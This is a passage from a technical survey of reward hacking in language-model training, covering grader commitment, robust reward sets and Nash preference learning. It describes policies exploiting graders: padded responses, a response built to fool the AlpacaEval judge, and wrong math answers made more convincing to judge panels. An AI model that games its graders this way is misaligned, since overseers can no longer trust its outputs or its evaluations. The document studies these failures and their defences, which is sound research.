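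The proof compares the defender's Nash and Stackelberg strategies with *minimax* strategies, which make the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible. In these games, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly the minimax ones. A Stackelberg strategy must also be minimax, because otherwise the defender could increase protection on all of the attacker's favorite targets at once and get a higher payoff.

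The condition fails if protection comes in fixed bundles. In another of their examples, one guard can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker has no interest in 3 or 4. Without commitment, the guard always protects 1 and 2, and the attacker chooses target 2, which leaves the defender with −2. If the defender commits to guarding 3 and 4 half the time, target 1 becomes as attractive as target 2, and an attack on target 1 leaves the defender with 9.5. The best commitment in this game redirects the attack to the target the defender minds losing least, rather than deterring it. A grader could likewise have reason to relax its checks to steer a policy into a milder exploit.

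The inspection game falls just outside this class because the grader cannot lower the policy's payoff from honest work. Its Stackelberg and Nash audit rates still coincide, although the policy behaves very differently under the two formulations.

Perhaps the most useful observation in this literature for training is Korzhyk and colleagues' point that a Stackelberg leader needs to know the follower's payoffs, while the follower only needs to know the leader's commitment. At a Nash equilibrium of a security game, an attacker that can't see the patrols has to work out the defender's strategy from the defender's payoffs. Security agencies can only guess an attacker's payoffs, but designers write the policy's reward themselves. The policy doesn't need information about what the designers value, because training adjusts it to whatever reward it receives.

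### When the policy is indifferent

The leader's advantage is assured only if ties go its way, as they do in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, also called *optimistic*. The *pessimistic*, or weak, version assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader likes least:

$$\text{optimistic: }\max_{\sigma_1}\max_{\sigma_2\in BR_2(\sigma_1)}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\qquad\quad\text{pessimistic: }\sup_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2\in BR_2(\sigma_1)}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

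De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, note that most research on games with one follower assumes optimism, which they consider unlikely to hold in real applications. According to *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (2018), Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the optimistic solution of a two-player game is easy to find, and von Stengel and Zamir showed the same for the pessimistic one, so computational convenience doesn't explain the choice. "Easy" here means easy given a complete table of actions, which nobody can write down for a language model.

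In the original inspection game, the two versions barely differ, because a slightly higher audit rate breaks the tie with almost no loss to the leader. Korzhyk and colleagues defend the optimistic convention because a leader can usually make such an adjustment.

But no adjustment works if the grader cannot distinguish the tied behaviors. Add an exploit that looks exactly like honest work, even to an auditor:

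| | Policy works honestly | Detectable exploit | Undetectable exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader checks cheaply** | grader 4, policy 1 | grader 0, policy 2 | grader 0, policy 1 |
| **Grader audits** | grader 3, policy 1 | grader 1, policy 0 | grader −1, policy 1 |

The optimistic solution does not change. The grader audits half the time, the policy works honestly, and the grader's side expects 3.5. However, the undetectable exploit now gives the policy the same payoff as honest work at every audit rate. If the grader audits more than half the time, the policy may choose that exploit and leave the grader's side with a negative payoff. If the grader audits less than half the time, the policy prefers the detectable exploit, and the grader's side gets a payoff equal to the audit rate. The best payoff the grader can guarantee is therefore just under 0.5, which it gets by auditing slightly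 less than half the time and accepting the detectable exploit.

A safety claim has to hold for whichever best response training happens to find. A good pessimistic solution supports such a claim because it shows that every best response is honest, whereas the optimistic equilibrium shows only that one is. A grader creates ties between best responses whenever it gives the same score to outputs that differ in ways designers care about. Shen and colleagues' formulation is optimistic because it optimizes over the reward and the policy together, which selects the designers' favorite among the policy's best responses. PARL avoids the question by assuming that the best response is unique.

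### When the best commitment still leaves exploits

Leading guarantees the grader the best payoff among its available commitments, but all of them may be bad. If audits catch only 40% of exploits, no audit rate deters the policy. Catching an exploit adds 2 to the grader's payoff and each audit subtracts 1, so an audit gains 0.8 on average, for a net loss of 0.2. The grader's best commitment is therefore never to audit, and the policy always exploits. Neither player is indifferent, so tie-breaking makes no difference. Whether a better commitment exists depends on what the grader can check, which is the subject of theorems about prover–verifier games.

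Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some exploitation is unavoidable. In their model, work has $N$ dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the grader measures only $K$ of them. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among all $N$, with diminishing returns in each. Designers give dimension $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the grader rewards each measured dimension with a weight $r_i>0$. The policy behaves as if its own weights were

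$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the grader measures dimension } i,\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the policy's behavior that the reward drives. The rest comes from the designers' objective, which the policy has partly internalized.

Wang and Huang proved that if every dimension gets some effort, the unmeasured ones always get less than the designers would choose. The policy allocates its effort so that, by its own weights, one more unit is worth the same on every dimension. The ratio of the policy's weight to the designers' weight is lowest on the unmeasured dimensions, where it is $1-\lambda$. Suppose one of these dimensions got at least as much effort as the designers would give it. An extra unit there would be worth so little to the policy that equal returns would require more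 effort than the designers would choose on the measured dimensions, and at least as much on the other unmeasured ones. The total would then exceed the budget, a contradiction.

For example, suppose two dimensions are equally valuable and the grader measures only one. Let quality grow with the square root of effort, $\lambda=\tfrac12$, and $r_1=w_1=w_2=1$. The policy's weights are then 1 and 0.5, so it spends 80% of its effort on the measured dimension instead of the optimal 50%, which lowers the total value of its work by 5%.

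The theorem is narrower than Wang and Huang suggest. They define finite evaluation as compressing $N$ dimensions into fewer than $N$ numbers and say that the result holds for any grader that does this. But the designers' objective, $\sum_i w_iq_i$, is a single number, so a grader that reported it accurately would satisfy the definition and cause no distortion. The formula for $\tilde w_i$ excludes this grader by giving some dimensions no reward. The theorem therefore applies to graders that ignore something designers value. Every real grader probably does this, but not simply because its output is finite.

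Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as policies use more tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of quality dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the measured share of dimensions falls towards zero. They conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound, but this doesn't follow in their model. With many equally valuable dimensions and the same numbers as above, the loss peaks at about 6% when the grader measures a third of them. The loss then shrinks towards zero as the measured share falls further, because fewer rewarded dimensions draw effort away from the rest.

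They also conjecture, with a partial argument, that a sufficiently capable policy would start working to make its output harder to evaluate. Commitment gives little protection against this, because the grader's accuracy can fall even when its rules are fixed.

### Letting the rewards go to zero

By the theorem, every positive reward causes some distortion, but the designers can make it as small as they like by shrinking the rewards. As every $r_i$ approaches zero, the policy's weights approach $(1-\lambda)w_i$, which are proportional to the designers' weights, so the policy's division of effort approaches the one they would choose. In the two-dimensional example, reducing the reward from 1 to 0.1 changes the split from 80–20 to 55–45 and the loss from 5% to 0.1%.

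The same example contradicts Wang and Huang's proposed corollary for predicting distortion, which says that a measured dimension gets too little effort if its reward weight is below its true weight. Here the reward weight is 0.1 and the true weight is 1, but the measured dimension still gets slightly too much effort. The direction of the distortion depends on how the ratio $\tilde w_i/w_i$ compares across dimensions, not on whether it is above or below one.

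If a grader in this model could choose its reward weights, it would choose zero. The policy uses its whole effort budget whether or not it is rewarded, and its objective already partly matches the designers', so the reward can only distort how it allocates effort. With $\lambda=1$, which Wang and Huang exclude, the policy maximizes only reward. Scaling down all the rewards by the same factor then changes nothing, because all the effort goes to the measured dimensions however small the rewards are. At exactly zero, the policy is indifferent between all allocations of effort.

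The economic theory that Wang and Huang adapt has a similar case for weak incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. If a test measures the first task without error and nothing measures the second, the best bonus rate is

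$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the marginal values of effort on the two tasks. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$, taken from the second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, is how much effort the second task loses for each extra unit on the first. If an extra hour of drilling takes half an hour from teaching students to think, the bonus should be $B_1-B_2/2$, which may be zero or negative even though drilling has some value.

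Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that it can be best to pay no bonus. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot, and the job is worthless without care. The contractor is willing to work up to some number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between punctuality and care. Under a fixed wage, the contractor therefore divides them as the homeowner wishes. If the homeowner adds any bonus for punctuality, the contractor spends all of the hours on punctuality and none on care.

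That last step relies on optimistic tie-breaking. An indifferent contractor might instead spend every hour on finishing early, and the fixed wage would then produce the same worthless job as the bonus. Wang and Huang's policy doesn't have this problem, because for any $\lambda$ below one its internalized objective breaks the tie in the designers' favor. For a language model, the equivalent of a fixed wage is to stop training on the reward, and how the model then divides its effort depends on what it learned beforehand.

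## Fifth view: train the policy against the worst plausible reward

To commit to a good reward, a grader needs some way to judge true value, which designers often lack. They may still be able to say which rewards are plausible. In the robust formulation, they specify a set $\mathcal R$ of rewards that could be the true one. An adversary picks the member that is worst for the policy, and the policy maximizes its average reward $J$ under that choice:

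$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{R\in\mathcal R}J(\pi,R).$$

If the true reward $U$ lies in the set, then

$$J(\pi^*,U)\;\ge\;\min_{R\in\mathcal R}J(\pi^*,R)\;=\;\max_\pi\min_{R\in\mathcal R}J(\pi,R).$$

The inequality holds because the minimum is taken over a set of rewards that includes $U$, and the equality holds because $\pi^*$ attains the maximum. This gives designers a lower bound on true performance, which limits how much harm the policy can do. It doesn't make the original proxy more accurate, and the true value can still fall while the lower bound rises.

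### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build their set from Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation-based definition of a proxy. The set contains every reward with mean $M$, standard deviation $V$ and correlation $r$ with the proxy, all measured on the reference policy's behavior. Let $z(y)$ be the proxy score, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Every reward in the set then has the form

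$$R(y)=M+V\Big[r\,z(y)+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;e(y)\Big],$$

where $e$ is the part of the reward that the proxy misses. It has mean 0 and variance 1, and does not correlate with $z$. The adversary controls only $e$.

To find the worst $e$, let $L(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be how much more common the policy has made each response, and let $a$ be the policy's average of $z$. Split $L$ into $1+a\,z$ and a remainder. The variance of $L$ under the reference policy is a measure of distance called the $\chi^2$ divergence, so the remainder has variance $\chi^2-a^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst $e$ is the remainder with its sign reversed, scaled to variance 1:

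$$R^*(y)=M+V\Big[r\,z(y)-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L(y)-1-a\,z(y)}{\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}}\Big],$$
$$\min_{R\in\mathcal R}J(\pi,R)=M+V\Big[r\,a-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}\Big].$$

A response gets a low worst-case reward if the policy has made it more common than its proxy score warrants. If the policy changes each probability exactly in proportion to $1+a\,z$, the remainder is zero and the policy incurs no penalty. The policy's true reward then rises by $r\,a\,V$, regardless of what the proxy misses.

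The proxy in this example is the reward model from the previous section that misjudged only the exploit, which makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers. The proxy's correlation with the truth is 0.99. With only three types of answer (good, empty and exploit), just two rewards share the truth's mean, spread and correlation with the proxy. One is the truth itself. The other assigns about +9 to an exploit and nearly the same values as the truth to the other two types. The robust policy writes good answers 99.96% of the time and exploits 0.04% of the time. Its true value is 0.998, compared with −5 for the policy that maximizes the proxy.

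That policy still exploits four times as often as the reference policy. Always writing good answers has a true value of 1 but a floor of only 0.994, because of the reward that overvalues exploits. Adding a few exploits raises the floor to 0.998 but lowers the true value to 0.998, so the floor is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' strict sense. The solution passes Laidlaw and colleagues' looser test, since the reference policy has a floor of $M$ and the robust policy's floor can't be lower.

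### Results in five environments

Because a formula solves the inner problem, developers don't have to train an adversary. In each round, the algorithm samples the policy's behavior and trains a classifier to distinguish it from the reference policy's. It estimates $L$ from the classifier's output, then updates the policy with PPO. In tasks with many steps, $L$ compares how often the two policies take each action in each situation.

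Liu and colleagues compared this max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method from Laidlaw and colleagues that maximizes the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Four of the five test environments simulate traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes. In the fifth, a language model trains on a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters serves as the true reward. The scores below are rescaled so that the reference policy gets 0.

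| | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic** | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| **Pandemic** | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| **Glucose** | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| **Tomato** | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| **Language model** | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policy has the better worst case in every environment, but in three of them its true reward is 25% to 35% lower than ORPO's. ORPO benefited from a penalty tuned on the true reward, which designers could not do in practice. Part of the worst-case improvement comes from training the classifier for longer. With the same longer training, ORPO reached −1.1 in the tomato environment, better than the max-min policy.

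The reference policy scores 0 by construction, so an exact solution would score at least 0. All the worst-case scores are negative, so training did not find an exact solution. The true reward still improved in all five environments, but the theorem does not guarantee this for these policies, because its lower bound on their improvement is negative.

A second version narrows the set by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. With the proxy's features, its worst-case scores are positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. But the true rewards also depend on features that the proxies leave out, commute time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic. With the true rewards' features, the worst-case scores fall to −0.12 and −0.17. The positive scores were therefore worst cases over sets that did not contain the true reward. Still, this version earned the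 highest true reward of any method in the pandemic environment and nearly the highest in traffic.

### An adversary that bends preferences

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, apply the same idea to Nash learning, where the preference model is normally fixed. Let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$. The adversary may replace these estimates with any probabilities $p$ that satisfy

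$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}}\Big]\le\rho.$$

The budget $\rho$ covers all pairs of responses to a prompt, so the adversary can spread it out or use it all on one pair. Turning an 80% majority into a tie uses 0.22, while doing the same to a 52% majority uses only 0.0008. The policy maximizes its win rate, with the usual KL penalties, against the worst combination of a rival policy and a preference function.

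Suppose people seem to prefer A to B 52% of the time and $\rho=0.01$. The true rate could then be from 45% to 59%. Without KL penalties, the ordinary Nash policy always gives A, which guarantees it a win rate of only 45%. The robust policy gives A 64% of the time and B otherwise, which guarantees nearly 47%. If the estimate of 52% is right, the robust policy loses slightly more than half its comparisons with the Nash policy.

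Finding the worst rival and the worst preferences together is hard, because the effect of each depends on the other. Ahmed and colleagues therefore replace the fixed budget with a penalty $\gamma$ on each unit of change the adversary makes. This gives a game with four players: the policy, its rival, the adversary and a player that sets the penalty. They proved that the new game's value is at most $\delta$ above the robust value and at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ below it, where $\delta$ is a truncation error and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the lowest penalty allowed. After $T$ rounds, the average of the policies is within order $1/\sqrt T+\rho\gamma_{\min}$ of the best robust policy.

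These bounds are too loose for the settings in the experiments. The proof requires $\gamma_{\min}$ to be at least $1/(4\tau)$, so the error term is at least $\rho/(4\tau)$. In the first experiment, $\tau=0.05$ and $\rho$ is typically 0.2, which allows an error of 1, the entire range of a win rate. Reducing the error term to 0.01 would require a budget $\rho$ of 0.002, enough to move one close comparison by about three percentage points. The constant in front of $1/\sqrt T$ also grows with $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 485 million at this $\tau$.

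A further condition, meant to remove the $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ term, can never hold as stated. It requires the best price to be at least $\gamma_{\min}$ for every pair of policies. But if the rival copies the policy, the two tie under every preference function, so the adversary gains nothing by changing preferences and the best price is zero.

Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees. The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each, where the preferences among the responses form a cycle with one narrow majority. With the inner problem solved directly, robust training closed 91% to 97% of the gap between the Nash policy's worst-case value and the best possible worst-case value.

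In the second experiment, the policies chose among eight continuations of each of 8,000 film reviews. The robust policy beat the Nash policy under 77% to 99% of randomly altered preference functions, though random changes are a weaker test than worst-case changes. The third experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. Three language models not used in training judged the summaries and preferred the robust policy's 49% to 73% of the time.

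### Risk under a fixed preference model

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) also train for bad cases, but keep the preference model fixed. In their *risk-sensitive preference games*, players care about the spread of outcomes as well as the average win rate. Suppose one answer beats three quarters of a rival's responses 70% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, while another beats every response 52% of the time. The first answer has the higher average win rate, 55%. A player that considers only the worst quarter of outcomes chooses the second answer, because its win rate there is 52% rather than 10%.

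This measure, called conditional value at risk, is equivalent to letting an adversary make any of the rival's responses up to four times as common. The adversary can change how much each comparison counts, but not which response wins. If the preference model overrates flattery, it does so in every comparison, and risk aversion doesn't correct the error. The framework can also apply risk measures across annotator groups, which protects minorities if the data records their preferences.

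Horwitz and colleagues proved that, as in Nash learning, developers need to train only one policy. They tested the approach on prompts that can elicit harmful answers. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy gave an answer that was both safer than its opponent's and preferred to it 37% of the time, compared with 27% for a risk-neutral policy. The evidence is thin because the figures come from 100 samples and have standard deviations of about 10 percentage points. A policy trained with a milder version of the risk measure did slightly worse than the risk-neutral policy on the worst quarter of two sets of unsafe prompts.

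### How large should the set be?

A wide set can make the policy too conservative. When $r$ is small, Liu and colleagues' objective favors policies close to the penalty-free path, $L=1+a\,z$, which ends when some response's probability reaches zero. If the lowest proxy score is two standard deviations below average, the path ends at $a=0.5$. With $r=0.4$, the guaranteed improvement there is only 0.2 standard deviations of the true reward.

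In practice, choosing the wrong size did more harm than excessive caution would. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of $r$ in the traffic environment, and only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a higher true reward than the reference policy. A policy that was only too cautious would have roughly matched the reference policy. In Ahmed and colleagues' artificial games, policies trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse than the Nash policy on every prompt when the adversary's actual budget was 0.05.

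Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no principled way to choose $r$ when it is unknown. They say they used the value with the best worst-case score, but this compares scores across different sets of rewards, and a higher $r$ usually makes the score look better. In the tomato environment, they used 0.4, which had the highest true reward, even though 0.2 had a better worst case. They also suggest estimating $r$ from a sample of responses with known true rewards and using the lower end of a confidence interval. Using the lower end is sensible because the floor also holds for higher correlations, as long as the policy outscores the reference policy on the proxy.

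Rare exploits can make that estimate wrong. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no exploits. If it contains none, the proxy matches the true reward on the whole sample, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, and the usual confidence interval has zero width. The set then contains only the proxy, and the policy always writes the exploit. Designers would need about 30,000 labeled answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit. If the reference policy never produces the exploit, no sample of that policy's answers will reveal it. The theorem excludes policies that write such answers, because the adversary could assign those answers any reward.

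For preferences, Ahmed and colleagues leave the budget $\rho$ to experts or users, or suggest deriving it from statistical bounds on the estimates. Eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs, and by a standard large-sample approximation, 100 labels per pair justify a budget of about 0.21 at 95% confidence. A budget of 0.01, one of those used in the film-review experiment, would require about 58,000 labels in total for a single prompt. Preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt, so developers must rely on the model to generalize across prompts, which these bounds don't cover.

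Even unlimited labels only show what the labelers would choose. If the labelers overrate flattery, more comparisons will justify a smaller set of plausible rewards around the wrong preference, and that set is less likely to contain the reward the designers want. To detect this error, designers need evidence from another source, such as experts who check the answers for accuracy.

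## Can a policy at a Nash equilibrium still exploit the preference model?

A policy can reach the Nash equilibrium by exploiting errors in the preference model. Munos and colleagues named the potential to avoid reward hacking as an advantage of optimizing preferences directly instead of through a learned reward, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest that reducing preferences to one number could lead to reward hacking. A preference model does remove the errors that come from forcing cyclic preferences onto a single scale, but it still makes errors of its own.

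### A padded response that wins every comparison

Suppose a policy can give a good response, a mediocre one, or a padded one that repeats itself. The preference model predicts that the padded response beats the good one 60% of the time and the mediocre one 70% of the time. But people actually prefer the good response to the padded one 90% of the time.

The padded response is a Condorcet winner under the preference model, so the Nash policy always gives it when there is no KL penalty. This equilibrium is unique, because a policy that sometimes gives another response wins less than half the time against one that always pads. The Nash policy's duality gap is zero under the model but 0.8 out of a possible 1 under people's preferences, because people prefer the good response to the padded one in 90% of comparisons.

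More generally, write $\mathcal P$ for the model's probabilities and $\mathcal P^*$ for the true ones. A Nash policy $\pi$ wins at least half the time under $\mathcal P$, so against any rival $\pi'$

$$\mathcal P^*(\pi\succ\pi')\;\ge\;\tfrac12-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[\mathcal P(y\succ y')-\mathcal P^*(y\succ y')\big].$$

The guarantee weakens by the amount that the model overrates the policy's responses against the rival's. Developers usually measure a preference model's error on other responses, such as those of the reference policy, and the error there can be much smaller. Suppose the reference policy pads 1% of the time and gives the other two responses equally often. Only about 1% of random pairs then contain a padded response and a good one. If the model is right about every other pair, its root-mean-square error is 0.05 and it would look excellent in a routine accuracy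 check, even though the Nash policy pads every time.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Zheng and colleagues on the language-model judge of AlpacaEval 2.0. One response, written to fool the judge and returned for every prompt, achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%. The benchmark compares each entry with only one opponent, so the result doesn't prove that the response would beat every alternative.

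### Are preference models easier to exploit than reward models?

Formenti and colleagues give a heuristic argument that they are. It concerns a single prompt with $K$ responses, for which annotators label each of the $M=K(K-1)/2$ pairs $n$ times, independently. The true preferences do fit a single scale, with

$$\mathcal P^*(y_i\succ y_j)=\tfrac12+r_i-r_j,\qquad \sum_i r_i=0,\qquad |r_i|\le\tfrac14.$$

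One method estimates each pair separately, from the share of its $n$ labels that favor each response. The other estimates a score for each response from all of its comparisons, then predicts each pair from the difference in scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error over all pairs is at most

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}}}_{\text{pair by pair}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}}_{\text{one score per response}}.$$

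The first bound is larger than the second by a factor of order $\sqrt K$. With 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, the bounds are 0.25 and 0.04. A Nash policy is therefore guaranteed to win at least 25% of its true comparisons with any rival if it is computed from the first set of estimates, and at least 46% if it is computed from the second.

The two methods differ in their errors as well as their upper bounds. If all the preferences are close to even, the standard error for a pair is about 5 percentage points with the first method and 0.7 with the second. The scores are more accurate because each pools the labels from 99 comparisons.

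The argument assumes the case that suits scalar models best. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), which proposed another way to approximate the Nash policy, gives an extreme example of the opposite case: a always beats b, b always beats c, and c always beats a. Each response wins half its comparisons, so the scoring method gives all three the same score and predicts a tie for every pair. Its error is 0.5 however many labels it gets. In the milder cycle with three equal groups of annotators, its error is always one sixth. With 87 labels per pair, we can be 95% confident that the pair-by-pair method does better.

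Real preference models also lie between the two methods. A language model that compares responses pools information too, because it uses the same parameters for every pair, but its predictions need not fit a single scale. Random errors in separate pairs rarely make a bad response beat every alternative, as the padded response did. That usually requires a systematic error, such as a bias toward longer responses, which can affect both kinds of model.

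Hosseini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about scalar models by a different argument. In their analysis, the worst-case loss with a preference model is proportional to $C$, their measure of thin coverage. Huang and colleagues showed that the loss with a reward model grows only with the square root of a similar quantity, which depends on the policy that developers want to match. If 1,000 responses are equally likely, the loss with a preference model is on the order of 1,000 times the model's error, compared with about 32 times for a reward model.

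Responses that never appear in the data cause a further problem for preference models. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses. Annotators always prefer the first to the second and have never compared the third with anything. A cautious reward model gives the third a low score, so the policy avoids it. But a policy trained against the worst plausible preferences gives the third response half the time, because a rival policy might choose it and win. Gupta and colleagues fix this by restricting the rival to responses that the data cover well.

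### How language models judge pairs

In practice the grader is often a prompted language model, or *judge*, which can score responses one at a time or choose between two. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models both ways. Their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. The models still picked winners when asked to choose, but on many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner changed between runs.

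Random changes do little harm to a Nash policy because they average out to a tie. A small but consistent bias does much more harm because it can create a Condorcet winner. Ahmed and colleagues call this problem *fragile consensus* because a small error in the estimated preferences can change the winner. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found consistent biases of this kind. Making a response more assertive, wordy or sycophantic changed judges' pairwise choices more often than their scores for individual responses, even though the judges were told to assess only whether the response followed the prompt.

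Some evidence also favors comparing pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier findings that pairwise judgments agree better with human judgments, and that judges that score one response at a time are more vulnerable to responses written to fool them. Training against a judge tends to produce such responses, so resistance to them may matter more than resistance to wordiness. The studies of judges can't settle this, because they hold the responses fixed.

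### Nash training under a second judge

If a policy has exploited its preference model, a different judge should rate its responses lower than that model does. Gupta and colleagues trained a policy with Nash-EMA, a method from the original Nash learning paper in which the opponent is a running average of past policies. A prompted Gemini model then compared its responses with the reference policy's. On summarization, the Nash policy's score levelled off below those of the policies that Gupta and colleagues had trained to be pessimistic about uncertain preferences. On helpfulness it matched them, but its responses were much longer and odder. Each method used the settings that gave it the best evaluation score, so developers without a second judge to help them choose settings could expect worse results.

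In Formenti and colleagues' short training runs, a separate judge preferred the Stackelberg leader to the Nash policy. By almost the same margin, it also preferred a policy trained only to avoid responses on which five preference models disagreed to the Nash policy. The comparison left out the starting model, so these results are only weak evidence that some of what the Nash policy learned was specific to its preference model.

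Hosseini and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that their method did not heavily exploit the preference model. Their linear-program method is the only one here that solves the game exactly. On Reddit posts, a judge not used to choose the responses preferred the method's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time with one sample and 73.5% with 64, and the rate was still rising. Heavy exploitation should have made the rate start to fall.

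With 64 samples, however, the method can find only exploits that the base model already produces fairly often. If one response in 100 is padded, 64 samples have a 47% chance of including a padded response, which the equilibrium then selects. If one in 10,000 is padded, the chance is less than 1%. Training can make rare responses common, so it puts much more pressure on the preference model than this test did.

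Tsai and colleagues used the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Over three rounds, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o also rated the training responses, supplied example answers and judged the result, so the gain could partly reflect GPT-4o's particular preferences. When a larger Llama model rated the responses instead, the policy kept 62% of the gain as judged by GPT-4o, so at least that part does not depend on using the same model for training and testing. But the practical method differs from the theory in that it replaces pairwise win rates with a judge's scores, keeps only pairs with a wide margin, and returns a single checkpoint, whereas the theorem concerns the average of all the policies. Its success or failure would therefore reveal little about the equilibrium.

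### Errors that become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured exploitation against correct answers, which a second judge cannot supply. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, judged its own solutions to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and accepted or rejected each one without seeing the correct answer. Direct preference optimization then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. A hidden check compared the final answers with the known solutions but was not used in training.

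The study is relevant because it shows what a policy learns from a judge with systematic errors. It doesn't use Nash learning, since the judge evaluates one answer at a time, no rival policy takes part, and the algorithm doesn't search for an equilibrium.

Zhou used an answer format that suppresses reasoning, which kept the policy's accuracy low. Over the full test set of 1,319 questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the acceptance rate did not inflate, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training algorithm. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes.

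Other judges fell for the same answers:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3, 4B (the policy's own judge)** | 65% | 91% |
| **Llama 3.1, 8B** | 48% | 57% |
| **Gemma 3, 12B** | 76% | 92% |
| **Qwen3, 14B** | 57% | 77% |
| **First three judges, unanimous** | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run in which the three-judge panel did best. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after self-play. Training the policy directly against the panel raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also accepted more of them, 85% instead of 56%.

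Zhou explains the panel's failure with a simple model. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, then so is any panel in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. A policy that learns to write more plausible wrong answers therefore fools all the judges at once. The model fits the data, though the Llama judge's small change suggests that only some of what fools one judge also fools the others.

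Zhou also gives a bound on the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy. If $a$ is the accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers accepted and $m$ the share of correct answers rejected, then

$$\text{gap}=\big[a(1-m)+(1-a)f\big]-a=(1-a)f-am\;\le\;1-a.$$

This bound is a matter of arithmetic, since no acceptance rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The informative finding is that training nearly reached the limit when accuracy was near 20%, with a gap of 0.74 out of a possible 0.79. When the policy could reason before answering, its initial accuracy was 84%, and the gap reached only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, where initial accuracy was 89%, there was no inflation.

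The result was also less consistent when a different model, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, played both roles. Three of five runs showed the same inflation, and two showed none.

### A judge that answers first

Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if in doubt didn't help much, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the policy's answer still in view. In a test on 128 questions, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well, and the judge accepted 97% of the correct answers.

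A judge that answers each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate is therefore at most its own error rate on those problems, about 7% here. When this kind of judge provided the training reward, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

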